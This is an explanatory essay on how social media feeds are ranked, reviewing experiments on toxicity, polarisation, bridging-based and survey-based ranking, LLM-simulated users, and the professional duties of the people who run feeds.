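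Hiding toxic posts can also harm the person reading the feed. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with 664 people that hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse than in the control group, and loneliness was 0.34 standard deviations higher. Hiding a similar amount of other content at random had no such effect on mental health. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and the researchers suggest that hiding toxic posts also hid what those peers were arguing about. If so, some of the loneliness may come from missing arguments that others can see, and hiding the posts from everyone might cause less of it.

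### Mistaking the loudest users for the public

Ranking can also affect what people believe about each other. Suppose a platform has 100 users. Ten have extreme views and post ten times a day, while the other 90 post once a day. The ten extreme users then write 100 of the 190 daily posts, or 53%. If the ranking shows each of their posts twice as often as other people's, their share of what users see rises to 69%. A chronological feed would bring that share back down to 53%, but they would still be overrepresented because they post more often.

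It is realistic to assume that some users are more active than others, since Cunningham and colleagues say that a small fraction of users commonly accounts for most engagement. Christopher Bail calls the result a "social media prism", which makes politics look more extreme than it is.

Readers also overestimate how outraged other people are when they post. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023), Twitter users reported how outraged they had felt when they wrote particular tweets, and other people then judged the outrage in the same tweets. The observers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported, and the error was larger among people who spent more time learning about politics on social media. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage made people overestimate the outrage of whole groups and believe that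 those groups were more hostile and extreme.

Such beliefs could change what people post. Someone who thinks everyone on their side is furious may write more furiously to fit in, which would be consistent with the 2021 findings on networks. However, the 2023 experiments tested how people read posts and did not test the effect of ranking. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, six months of altered feeds did not detectably change how much support for political violence participants thought there was, but the people around them were still posting for the ordinary ranking.

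### How early clicks decide what later readers see

A popularity ranking lets readers influence what others see without ever interacting. One person's click moves an article up the list, which makes the next person more likely to see it. D'Ignazi and colleagues modelled this loop and then tested it with people.

In the model, each reader sees ten articles about the same event and clicks one. Two things determine the choice: the article's position and how well its politics match the reader's. If *r* is the position, counted from the top, and *C* is the reader's underlying tendency to click articles with that political leaning, then:

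Chance of a click ∝ β^(10 − *r*) × *C*

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The larger β is, the greater the advantage of a high position. Each click then adds to the article's popularity:

- 1 point for a click alone
- 1 + η points for a click followed by a like or share

η (eta) sets the reward for active engagement, and λ (lambda) sets the degree of personalisation. When λ is 0, everyone sees the same ranking. When λ is 1, left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers each have a separate ranking, and only their own group's actions affect it.

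The researchers showed 432 Americans articles in random order. They estimated β at 1.09, which makes the top article about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the bottom one, other things being equal. Readers preferred articles that matched their views. After clicking, readers with extreme views liked or shared the article about half the time, while other readers did so 30–40% of the time.

That difference in activity can reverse a ranking. Suppose a centrist article gets 30 clicks and ten likes, while an extreme one gets 22 clicks and 11 likes. Each click adds one point and each like adds η points. If η is 0, the centrist article leads by 30 points to 22. If η is 100, the extreme article leads by 1,122 points to 1,030. The extreme article moves up, and readers with milder views then click it more often because it is higher on the list.

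The second experiment had 1,534 participants and rankings that changed as people clicked. It compared a shared ranking based only on clicks (η = 0, λ = 0) with separate rankings that strongly rewarded likes and shares (η = 100, λ = 1). The table gives the average position of each kind of article, where 1 is the top.

| Ranking | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
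|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, clicks only | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalised, left-wing readers | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalised, centrist readers | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Personalised, right-wing readers | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Under the personalised rankings, left-wing and right-wing readers clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less often on centrist ones. Centrist readers' choices did not clearly change.

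The experiment shows that the loop can work with real people, but its settings were extreme. A like or share counted for 101 times as much as a click alone. The experiment changed this weighting and personalisation together, so only the simulations can separate their effects. In the simulations, personalisation had the stronger effect. The researchers ran just three independent rankings for each topic and condition, too few for a significance test that treats each ranking as one observation. Participants also had to choose an article about a controversial subject, whereas on Facebook they could have scrolled past to other posts. The researchers measured clicks, so the results don't show whether anyone's opinions changed.

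### Similar problems without engagement ranking

Some of these problems may arise even without an engagement algorithm. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a social network of 500 users, each played by the language model GPT-4o-mini and based on a respondent to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

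In the basic version, characters overwhelmingly followed their own political side. The average score was −0.84 on a scale where −1 means all links stay within a side and 0 means half of them cross. Attention was also very unequal, with 10% of posts receiving 90% of reposts. More partisan characters had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, which would explain about 1% of the variation in follower counts. In one of the five runs, the correlation almost disappeared.

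Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation. Their basic version doesn't quite show this, because half of each character's timeline was widely reposted posts by strangers, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. The version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order is a better test. Attention was much more equal in that version, and the most popular character averaged 56 followers instead of 203. But characters followed their own side just as strongly, and the link between partisanship and popularity became stronger.

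If real platforms work the same way, engagement ranking concentrates attention but isn't the main reason people sort themselves into camps. Larooij and Törnberg blame reposting. People repost what provokes them, the accounts they repost gain followers, and the new pattern of who follows whom determines what spreads next. This fits the evidence that hostile posts attract shares and that likes encourage outrage, since people can share and like posts on a chronological feed too. The disagreement is about how much ranking adds to these effects.

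A second reason to doubt that ranking has transformed public debate is that it cannot do much direct harm through posts that hardly anyone sees. Stray and colleagues cite several studies from 2019 to 2024 which found that most users rarely encounter untrustworthy or misleading content. On Facebook in 2020, only about 3% of what people saw was uncivil.

Even a small share of toxic posts can add up to a noticeable number. In the first toxicity experiment, Twitter offered participants an average of 187 posts and comments a day on their computers. The extension hid 7.2% of these as toxic, or about 13 a day, although the participants were heavy users. Rare posts can also influence what gets published. An editor who sees that attacks get the most shares may commission more of them, even if the average reader sees only one or two a day.

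### How much simulated users can settle

Simulations let researchers change everyone's feed at once, which they can't do on a real platform. The results are informative only if the simulated users behave enough like real people. Larooij and Törnberg call their own findings a starting point. Their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), describes poor validation as one of the field's key weaknesses.

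Simulations could err in either direction. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that simulated users often drift towards agreement instead of sustaining the conflicts seen on real platforms, so a simulation may understate hostility. But a language model told to play a Republican may act out a stereotype and follow only other Republicans.

Small design choices can also change a simulation's results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. Changing the layout of a character's description, but not its content, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points and another model's by one point. In a simulated social network, polarisation depended on how the researchers had connected the users at the start. Ye and colleagues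 argue that claims about what a policy would do need the strictest checks.

Some results hold up under such checks. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other language models and found the same general pattern. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports that rerunning a different echo-chamber simulation, even with the original code, gave different numbers but the same trends. This is a reason to trust the direction of an effect more than its size.

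In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones by adding news to the feeds of 13,835 simulated users. Engagement with news rose, as it had in an earlier experiment with people, and by a similar amount relative to the news added. But the feeds came from a fixed pool of real tweets, so the simulated users weren't writing for each other. The comparison supports the simulation only for individual reactions, which ordinary experiments can already measure.

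D'Ignazi and colleagues come closer to testing a collective effect, because real people's clicks changed what later participants saw. Their simulated and experimental results correlated at 0.88 across the four topics and two rankings. But each ranking received only about 250 clicks. Participants also didn't write the articles, so the experiment can't show how parties or newsrooms would adapt.

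## Ranking feeds for goals other than engagement

A company can change what its feed promotes without returning to chronological order. It can keep the value model and add terms for signals other than clicks, comments and watch time. These include quality scores, survey answers, users' own settings and estimates of whether a post would appeal to people who usually disagree with each other.

Suppose a company adds the probability that a user would call a post worth their time, multiplied by a weight *b*:

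Value = engagement score + *b* × Pr("worth my time")

In the earlier example, the calm post scored 0.26 on predicted likes, comments and shares, and the angry one scored 0.59. If the user has a 0.6 probability of calling the calm post worth their time and a 0.2 probability of saying so about the angry one, the calm post ranks higher once the survey weight *b* is above about 0.83. A smaller weight raises both scores without changing their order. A company can therefore truthfully say that it ranks by survey answers while its feed stays much the same.

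### Quality scores and the long run

An item's quality score is the same for every viewer. It may measure, for example, how informative the item is or how likely it is to be spam. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has used professional raters' judgements of whether posts inform, connect or entertain.

Many participants in the 2024 workshop had found that posts with higher engagement tended to be of lower quality, especially posts about politics or health. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. In 2021 and 2022 Facebook released lists of its most-viewed posts. Between 60% and 80% of the posts failed basic checks, for instance because the account was anonymous or had copied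 its content.

Giving weight to quality therefore tends to reduce engagement at first, but in tests at two companies it increased engagement later. When YouTube began to demote trashy and tabloid-style videos, people were spending 0.5% less time watching after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than the holdout group, which kept the old ranking. Facebook did the reverse, removing some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users.

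An engineer relying on a two-week launch test would probably have rejected YouTube's change and approved Facebook's. These results are the best evidence that a company can improve its feed without losing users, but they cover only two companies. YouTube's figures come from one of its executives, and Facebook's from leaked documents and a journalist's book. Companies are also more likely to talk about changes that worked. People may quickly regret clicking on a misleading headline, so demoting clickbait may help a company keep users in a way that demoting a popular partisan commentator would not.

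### Asking about single posts

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items. A company asks a small random sample of users a question, then trains a model on their answers to predict everyone else's. Random sampling gives less weight to the few very active users who dominate likes and comments. But the predictions are often poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so its model explained only about 4% of the variation.

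Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Most people give a post four or five out of five, so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Surveys can still improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

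In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta tested a newer survey question, which asked users how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Adding these answers to a model that predicted who would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%, while adding "worth your time" answers didn't help.

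The team then trained a second model to predict *p*, the probability of a positive answer, for every user and video. The ranking uses it as follows:

- If *p* is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus to the video's score.
- If *p* is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − *p*), where β sets the strength of the penalty.
- Otherwise, leave the score alone.

In a 14-day test, visits per user rose by 0.03%, reports of bad content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. The new ranking evidently showed people fewer videos they disliked. But the question measures whether people expect to return, not whether they want to or would be better off if they did. A student who uses TikTok only because her friends do could truthfully answer "very likely".

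### Settings that few people use

User controls are buttons and settings that let people change what they will see later, for example by muting a topic or choosing a chronological feed. On most platforms, only a few per cent of users use controls other than following accounts. One platform increased the use of its controls up to tenfold by making them easier to find.

The default setting matters far more. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the option on. When Meta hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden.

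Few people give negative feedback, but it can help platforms rank everyone's feed. A 2022 Facebook analysis found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When the company used these negative reactions to predict which posts people would dislike, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral content became 8–10% less common. Some users report posts to harm their rivals, so platforms sometimes limit how much any one person's reports count.

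Language models might make controls easier to use. Someone could write "more local news, fewer arguments", and a model would score each post on how well it fits the request. The value model would then include that score as another term. Workshop participants discussed this idea but had little evidence for it, and they doubted that people who ignore a simple button would write whole sentences. A model would also need enough information about each post to follow the instruction.

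### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours content valued by people on different sides of a divide. A plain average of their ratings would not do this. Suppose Democrats give one post five out of five and Republicans give it one, while both groups give another post three. Both posts average three, but if the system uses the lower of the two groups' ratings, the divisive post scores one and the other scores three.

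Community Notes, the feature on X that lets users add corrections to posts, applies a similar principle by favouring notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful. Twitter's researchers reported in 2022 that readers rated such notes as more helpful and that they were better at correcting false information. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience were much higher in quality than those with a one-sided audience, with more respectful language and less engagement with bullying.

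These are correlations, and neither shows how a bridging feed affects its readers. Two recent field experiments tested related methods on real feeds, using language models to assess the posts.

### Moving hostile posts down on X

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) tested ranking by democratic values on a fixed feed. GPT-4 scored posts for antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers moved the most antidemocratic posts down. Participants who read this feed averaged 69 on a measure of partisan animosity, compared with 75 for those who read a feed ranked by engagement. Both groups spent about the same time reading.

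In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues applied the method to people's own feeds on X. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their ranked feed. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

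The experiment lasted ten days, and the feeds stayed unchanged for the first three. It consisted of two tests, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, so participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, it inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, and exposure rose by 23%.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on the 100-point feeling thermometer, while those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. The first group also reported less anger and sadness while reading their feed, and the second group reported more, but these emotional differences had disappeared by the final survey.

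Each result is only just statistically significant; the 95% confidence interval for the calmer feed, for example, runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. But the results are more convincing together than either is alone, because feelings moved in opposite directions in the two tests, as predicted. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Nobody knows how long the change lasts. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* quotes a commentary by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who warn that results from one platform or year may not hold for another.

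The effect on engagement is less clear. In the 2024 version of the paper, neither time spent nor likes changed significantly. People with the calmer feed liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, but the study was too small to confirm this difference of about a sixth.

The extension removed no posts from the feed and worked without X's cooperation. Stanford University (2025) suggests that similar tools may one day let users control how their own feeds are ranked.

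### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested a wider range of changes for much longer. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three winners and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, they used a browser extension to test the five algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit. Of the 9,386 Americans in the study, 2,729 were in a control group that kept the normal ranking, and about 1,300 to 1,450 were assigned to each new algorithm.

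*Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if a classifier found six qualities in them: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also subtracted points for harmful qualities:

Score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Divisive rhetoric here includes fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, while toxicity includes insults and threats. For example, a well-argued but furious post might score 0.6 for bridging, 0.6 for divisive rhetoric and 0.2 for toxicity, while a milder post scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. *Uprank Bridging* ranks the furious post first because its bridging score is higher. With penalties for divisive rhetoric and toxicity, the furious post drops to 0.2 and ranks below the milder post, which scores 0.4.

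The competition winners brought in new posts. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict political clichés, such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California. *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both average Democrats and average Republicans would find valuable. *Add News* filled up to 15% of the feed with stories matched to each person's interests, drawn from 95 reliable outlets with a range of political leanings.

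The table shows each ranker's effect compared with the control group. Polarisation and user experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Affective polarisation | User experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
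| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| All five, as reported | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

Together, the rankers reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party averaged about 40 points and shrank by about 1.5 points, though that change on its own was not quite statistically significant. People seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own.

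Only *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had clear individual effects on polarisation. The second did better overall, because it also raised general trust in other people and did not clearly worsen users' experience. *Add News* did worsen users' experience, possibly because, as Stray and colleagues suggest, news can be unpleasant to read. The measure of experience combined questions about whether people had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world.

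The rankers had no clear overall effect on well-being, empathy with the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. Even *Add News*, which the researchers designed to inform people, did not detectably improve their knowledge.

*Diverse Approval* is the closest of the five to bridging-based ranking in the strict sense, and it had the smallest effect on polarisation. But it relied on a language model's guesses about what Democrats and Republicans would approve of, and nobody had systematically checked those guesses. Its small effect is therefore weak evidence about ranking by the approval of real people on both sides.

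### How far to trust a small effect

Stray and colleagues examined ten main outcomes. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result as strong as the one for polarisation. The estimated effects of all five rankers on polarisation were in the same direction, but this adds less support than it seems to because the rankers shared a control group. If that group happened to become more polarised, all five rankers would appear to reduce polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues provide stronger support, as they found a change in the same direction in a separate study with different participants.

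Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and only 3,739 completed the final survey. Similar proportions dropped out of the treatment and control groups, so dropout probably didn't create the effect, but those who stayed may not be typical users.

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st. The workshop participants would have expected an effect of about this size, because ranking changes usually move broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues note that affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year, so a 1.5-point reduction would undo about two and a half years of that rise. The annual rise is small compared with the differences between people, so this comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is.

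Other methods reduce polarisation more per person. A review of attempts to reduce polarisation found an average improvement of 5.4 points, but most of them involved a single session, and the reviewers doubted that the effects would last or that anyone could deliver them to millions of people. A platform can apply a new ranking to all its users every day, so even one or two points seem worth having if the drawbacks are small.

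How much the benefit matters also depends on what affective polarisation leads to. Stray and colleagues link it to political violence and weaker support for democratic rules, but acknowledge that other scholars find little evidence for such links. Their own results don't strengthen the case, because polarisation fell but support for violence stayed the same.

### Would the effect grow?

Simply running the rankers for longer would probably not make the effect much larger. By the last survey, they had been running for about three or four months, and users usually adjust to a new ranking in about three months. Piccardi and colleagues also found a change of similar size after one week. The comparison is rough because they measured only feelings towards the other party, on one platform, and targeted hostile posts more directly.

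Wider use is a better reason to expect a larger effect. The extension worked only on computers, but people do most of their scrolling on phones, and a platform could change the feed on both. Changing everyone's feed could also lead people to write less hostile posts. But some writers would look for ways to make attacks score well, and they could exploit weaknesses in the classifiers. Stray and colleagues had to drop a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly rewarded long comments.

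Nobody has measured these wider effects, so any forecast of their size is guesswork.

### What it would cost a platform

People spent more time on X with four of the five rankers, though only two of the increases were clear. This suggests that X's existing ranking did not already maximise time spent. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform may be able to serve society better without harming its own interests.

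The overall figures for time should be treated with some caution. The tables give almost identical results for all five rankers combined and for the two *Uprank Bridging* rankers combined, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. For X, the five separate estimates average an increase of 0.13 minutes a day, while those for the two bridging rankers average 0.31, close to the reported 0.32. The headline increase therefore probably describes only the two bridging rankers and overstates the result for all five.

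On Facebook, the loss was between 0.29 and 0.37 minutes a day, depending on which figure is right, or 5–7% of the time participants spent there on their computers. Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small, but few companies would agree, given that Meta's researchers present a 0.03% increase in visits as a success. Time is also only a rough guide to profit. The experiment did not measure advertising revenue, which probably fell on Facebook in the earlier experiment that hid toxic posts.

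Former and current platform staff writing in Lawfare argue that companies that want to last must consider more than engagement, including whether people enjoy using the platform. The quality holdouts support this argument, at least for clickbait. The evidence on political hostility is less clear, even on X, where one experiment found more time spent and the other found no significant change. Users would probably spend less time on Facebook, at least for the first few months. It is unknown whether they would later come back more often, as they did on YouTube.

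### Is this just another kind of steering?

A company that ranks posts to make its users less hostile is still trying to change them, and some will not share its goal. A committed party member may not want to feel cooler towards her own side. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* lowers the score of moral outrage whether or not the outrage is justified, so an angry report of real corruption could rank below a pleasant but trivial post. A rule that requires approval from both sides also works against any cause that one side rejects, even if the cause is just.

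Stray and colleagues accept that designing algorithms to change attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions. They reply that conflict is a normal part of democracy, and that they want to make it constructive instead of destructive, not remove it or make people agree. They therefore measured hostility, empathy and support for violence, leaving people free to disagree about policy as strongly as before.

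This is a good answer to the charge that they want everyone to hold the same opinions. But none of their main outcomes measured policy opinions, so the experiment can't show that the rankers left those opinions unchanged. The reply also doesn't settle who should decide which conflicts are destructive. The researchers chose the measures in this experiment, and on a commercial platform the owner would choose them.

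Companies that rank for engagement also steer people, and with less thought for where they end up, but that doesn't entitle a company to pursue any goal it likes. Announcing a new ranking and letting users turn it off, the earlier remedy for covert re-ranking, would not be enough, because so few people use such controls that the default would still determine what nearly everyone sees. A company could explain both rankings to a random sample of users, let them try each for a month and ask which should be the default. Their answers would be better evidence of consent than the number of users who left the new ranking on.

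## Professional and social norms for those who run feeds

A company could ask a sample of users to choose the default ranking and learn what those users want. It would still have to decide what it owes them, and what it owes people who never open the app but live among those who do. Laws cover some of these obligations, but many ranking decisions are legal whichever option the company chooses.

Most writers on the subject argue by analogy, comparing the people who run feeds to doctors, newspaper editors, engineers or governments. Each comparison implies different duties.

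### The fiduciary

A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, must act in another person's interest. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), the law professor Jack Balkin argues that many online companies are fiduciaries. Clients depend on a lawyer's expertise, can't monitor the lawyer's work, and confide in the lawyer because the profession encourages them to. In return, the lawyer must not misuse what they reveal. Online services likewise invite trust, but they keep their operations secret, and users can't follow what happens to their data. Balkin concludes that these companies have similar but perhaps narrower duties, depending on the kind of trust each encourages.

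Balkin's *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) argues that companies owe duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty to the people whose data they collect, and that these duties also bind anyone with whom the companies share the data.

Ranking uses personal data, so these duties would apply to it. Suppose a platform infers from a man's late-night scrolling that he is lonely. It could show him a local choir without breaching its duty of loyalty, but it could not use the same inference to show him gambling videos. Ranking by predicted watch time is harder to judge. If he has set himself a daily limit and keeps reaching it, a strict duty of loyalty would require the platform to stop using watch time to rank his feed, while a weaker duty might only require it to respect the limit.

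In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), the law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog treat the strictness of the duty as a separate choice. Full fiduciary duties would protect people most, but could make large-scale use of data very costly. The duty might also cover more than the order of posts. In written answers to the US Senate, Hartzog (2023) listed distraction by intrusive notifications among the harms to consumers.

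The information fiduciary proposal gained broad support, and more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill to enact it, according to *Symposium*, a post by the law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen. They were unconvinced, and their post sets out several differences between Facebook and a doctor. Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and as long as advertisers are its only paying customers, what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. A doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, but Facebook doesn't need to track people across the internet to connect them with friends. Patients also usually understand the basic terms of the relationship, whereas surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know it collected data to classify their interests. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen add that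 the idea could make people complacent about the platforms' power.

Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, responds to Khan and Pozen's argument that a company's duties to its users would conflict with its duties to shareholders. Delaware law, on which Khan and Pozen rely, requires directors to pursue profit within the law. A director who knowingly had the company break a legal duty to its users could be liable, even if profits rose. Financial firms already have duties to both clients and shareholders, and Tuch finds no sign that courts or the firms themselves see such a conflict. In his view, a company's self-interest is often the reason to impose fiduciary duties on it.

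Balkin also considers the two sets of duties compatible, but he expects his model to transform existing businesses and wants competition reforms alongside it. This position comes close to accepting the objection about advertising. Tuch leaves open how much companies would have to change and asks supporters to specify the duties more precisely.

Tuch's reply works only if the duty to users is a legal one. Directors must obey the law even when it costs money, but they don't have to follow a professional ideal. Following the ideal is sometimes profitable, as when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos and people eventually watched more. When it isn't, Khan and Pozen's objection probably describes what directors will do. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* argues that directors' existing duties already cover the use of data, because they must protect the business from foreseeable liability.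 This gives directors a reason to avoid lawsuits rather than a duty of loyalty to users.

A company that is loyal to its users could still harm the public by giving partisans the one-sided feeds they ask for. According to The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty*, Richards and Hartzog want lawmakers to define users' "best interests" to include the collective good. This addresses the problem but weakens the comparison to lawyers, since a lawyer who weighed the public good against a client's case would hardly be loyal.

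### Software that works for the user

Another option is to give each person a loyal assistant instead of asking the platform to be loyal. In 2020 Anthony Aguirre and colleagues proposed "AI loyalty" as a design goal, meaning that an AI system should put its user's interests first and its makers should minimise and disclose conflicts of interest. Persuasion's *Attention Is Power* applies a similar idea to feeds and calls for "attention agents" that serve users rather than advertisers.

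In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes a recommender in which a language model would ask people what they want to see, search their feeds for it, and ask why whenever they rejected a suggestion. It could learn to tell real AI research from an influencer's post about AI, a distinction that clicks capture poorly.

Lazar wrote about GPT-4, and models have improved greatly since, so their ability is probably no longer the main obstacle. The agent needs access to the feed, which browser extensions can provide on computers but not in phone apps. It also needs funding, and an agent funded by advertising would have the same conflict of interest as the platform. Lazar is generally sceptical of letting users add their own ranking software, because many individually sensible choices can still produce a bad public debate.

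### The editor

Newspaper editors also choose what people see, and they have had longer than feed operators to work out what they owe their readers. Under the code of the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, they should seek the truth, minimise harm, act independently and be accountable. Many would add a duty of public service, like the BBC's mission to inform, educate and entertain.

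Accuracy is the hardest of these norms to apply to ranking. An editor has normally read a story before putting it on the front page, while an engagement model ranks posts without assessing whether they are true. Language models can now read every political post before it appears, as they did in the experiments on X, but checking a claim takes more than reading it. An editor, for example, can telephone the source. More realistic options for a platform are to judge outlets rather than individual stories, as *Add News* did with its list of 95, or to hold back a fast-spreading claim until someone has checked it.

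Independence fits better because it concerns the people in charge. Lazar mentions that after Twitter's chief executive complained about getting too little attention on the platform, his posts seem to have gone to the top of everyone's recommendations. A newspaper owner who ordered the same treatment would be breaking a familiar rule, and that rule applies unchanged to a feed.

The norm of public service gives those who run a feed a positive goal. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* points out that a rule against promoting falsehoods gives no guidance on which true stories a news recommender should choose. An editor might want readers to see a range of views over a month. Most recommenders don't plan that far ahead, so a feed could offer a reasonable mix on every screen and still never show a subject its user ought to know about.

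Readers cannot hold a feed to account as they can a newspaper. Everyone sees the same front page and can complain about it, but nobody else sees a particular person's feed. *Building Human Values* describes a partial substitute, a public log in which the company would record the aim of each ranking change, the evidence behind it and what was altered. For example, the company might record that it demoted certain sources because fact-checkers had rated many of their stories false.

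Editors also have failings, and a feed run entirely on their judgement would repeat them. Lazar credits social media with helping minority groups find each other after decades of programmes made for the average viewer.

### The engineer

Engineers can have duties to the public regardless of what their employer wants. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, states in its 2018 code of ethics that the public good is the central concern of all professional computing work. Under the code, members should avoid harm, thoroughly evaluate the risks of their systems and take special care with systems that become part of society's infrastructure, as the largest feeds have.

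An engineer who finds that a new ranking increases comments and bullying therefore has to report both. Under the code, whistleblowing may be necessary if managers ignore a serious risk. Frances Haugen did this in 2021 when she released internal Facebook documents, which are the source of much of what outsiders know about the company's ranking.

The ACM's code of ethics is weak in practice. The ACM can expel members, but unlike a medical board, it can't stop anyone from working in the profession. In 2018, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas. Telling participants to consider the code had no observable effect on their decisions.

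Pay probably matters more. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Feeds*, a set of standards from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, that technology companies often give each team an objective and a few measurable results to reach within a few quarters or a year. Employees' pay and recognition may depend on those results. An engineer whose target is the time users spend on a feed has little reason to look for harm that would take two years to appear.

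### Experiments without consent

The best-known test of these duties is an experiment that Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. The researchers counted the emotional words in what these users wrote.

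People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative ones. Those who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The researchers called this "emotional contagion", though a word count can't show whether people felt different or only matched their friends' tone.

The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. In medical research, informed consent means that people know what a study involves and can refuse to take part, which they can't do if they haven't heard of it. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the project, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal later published a statement of concern. It accepted that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow federal research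 rules, but noted that the company's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the right to opt out.

Some defenders replied that the effect was tiny. But Facebook couldn't have known that beforehand, since the experiment was meant to find out how large the effect was.

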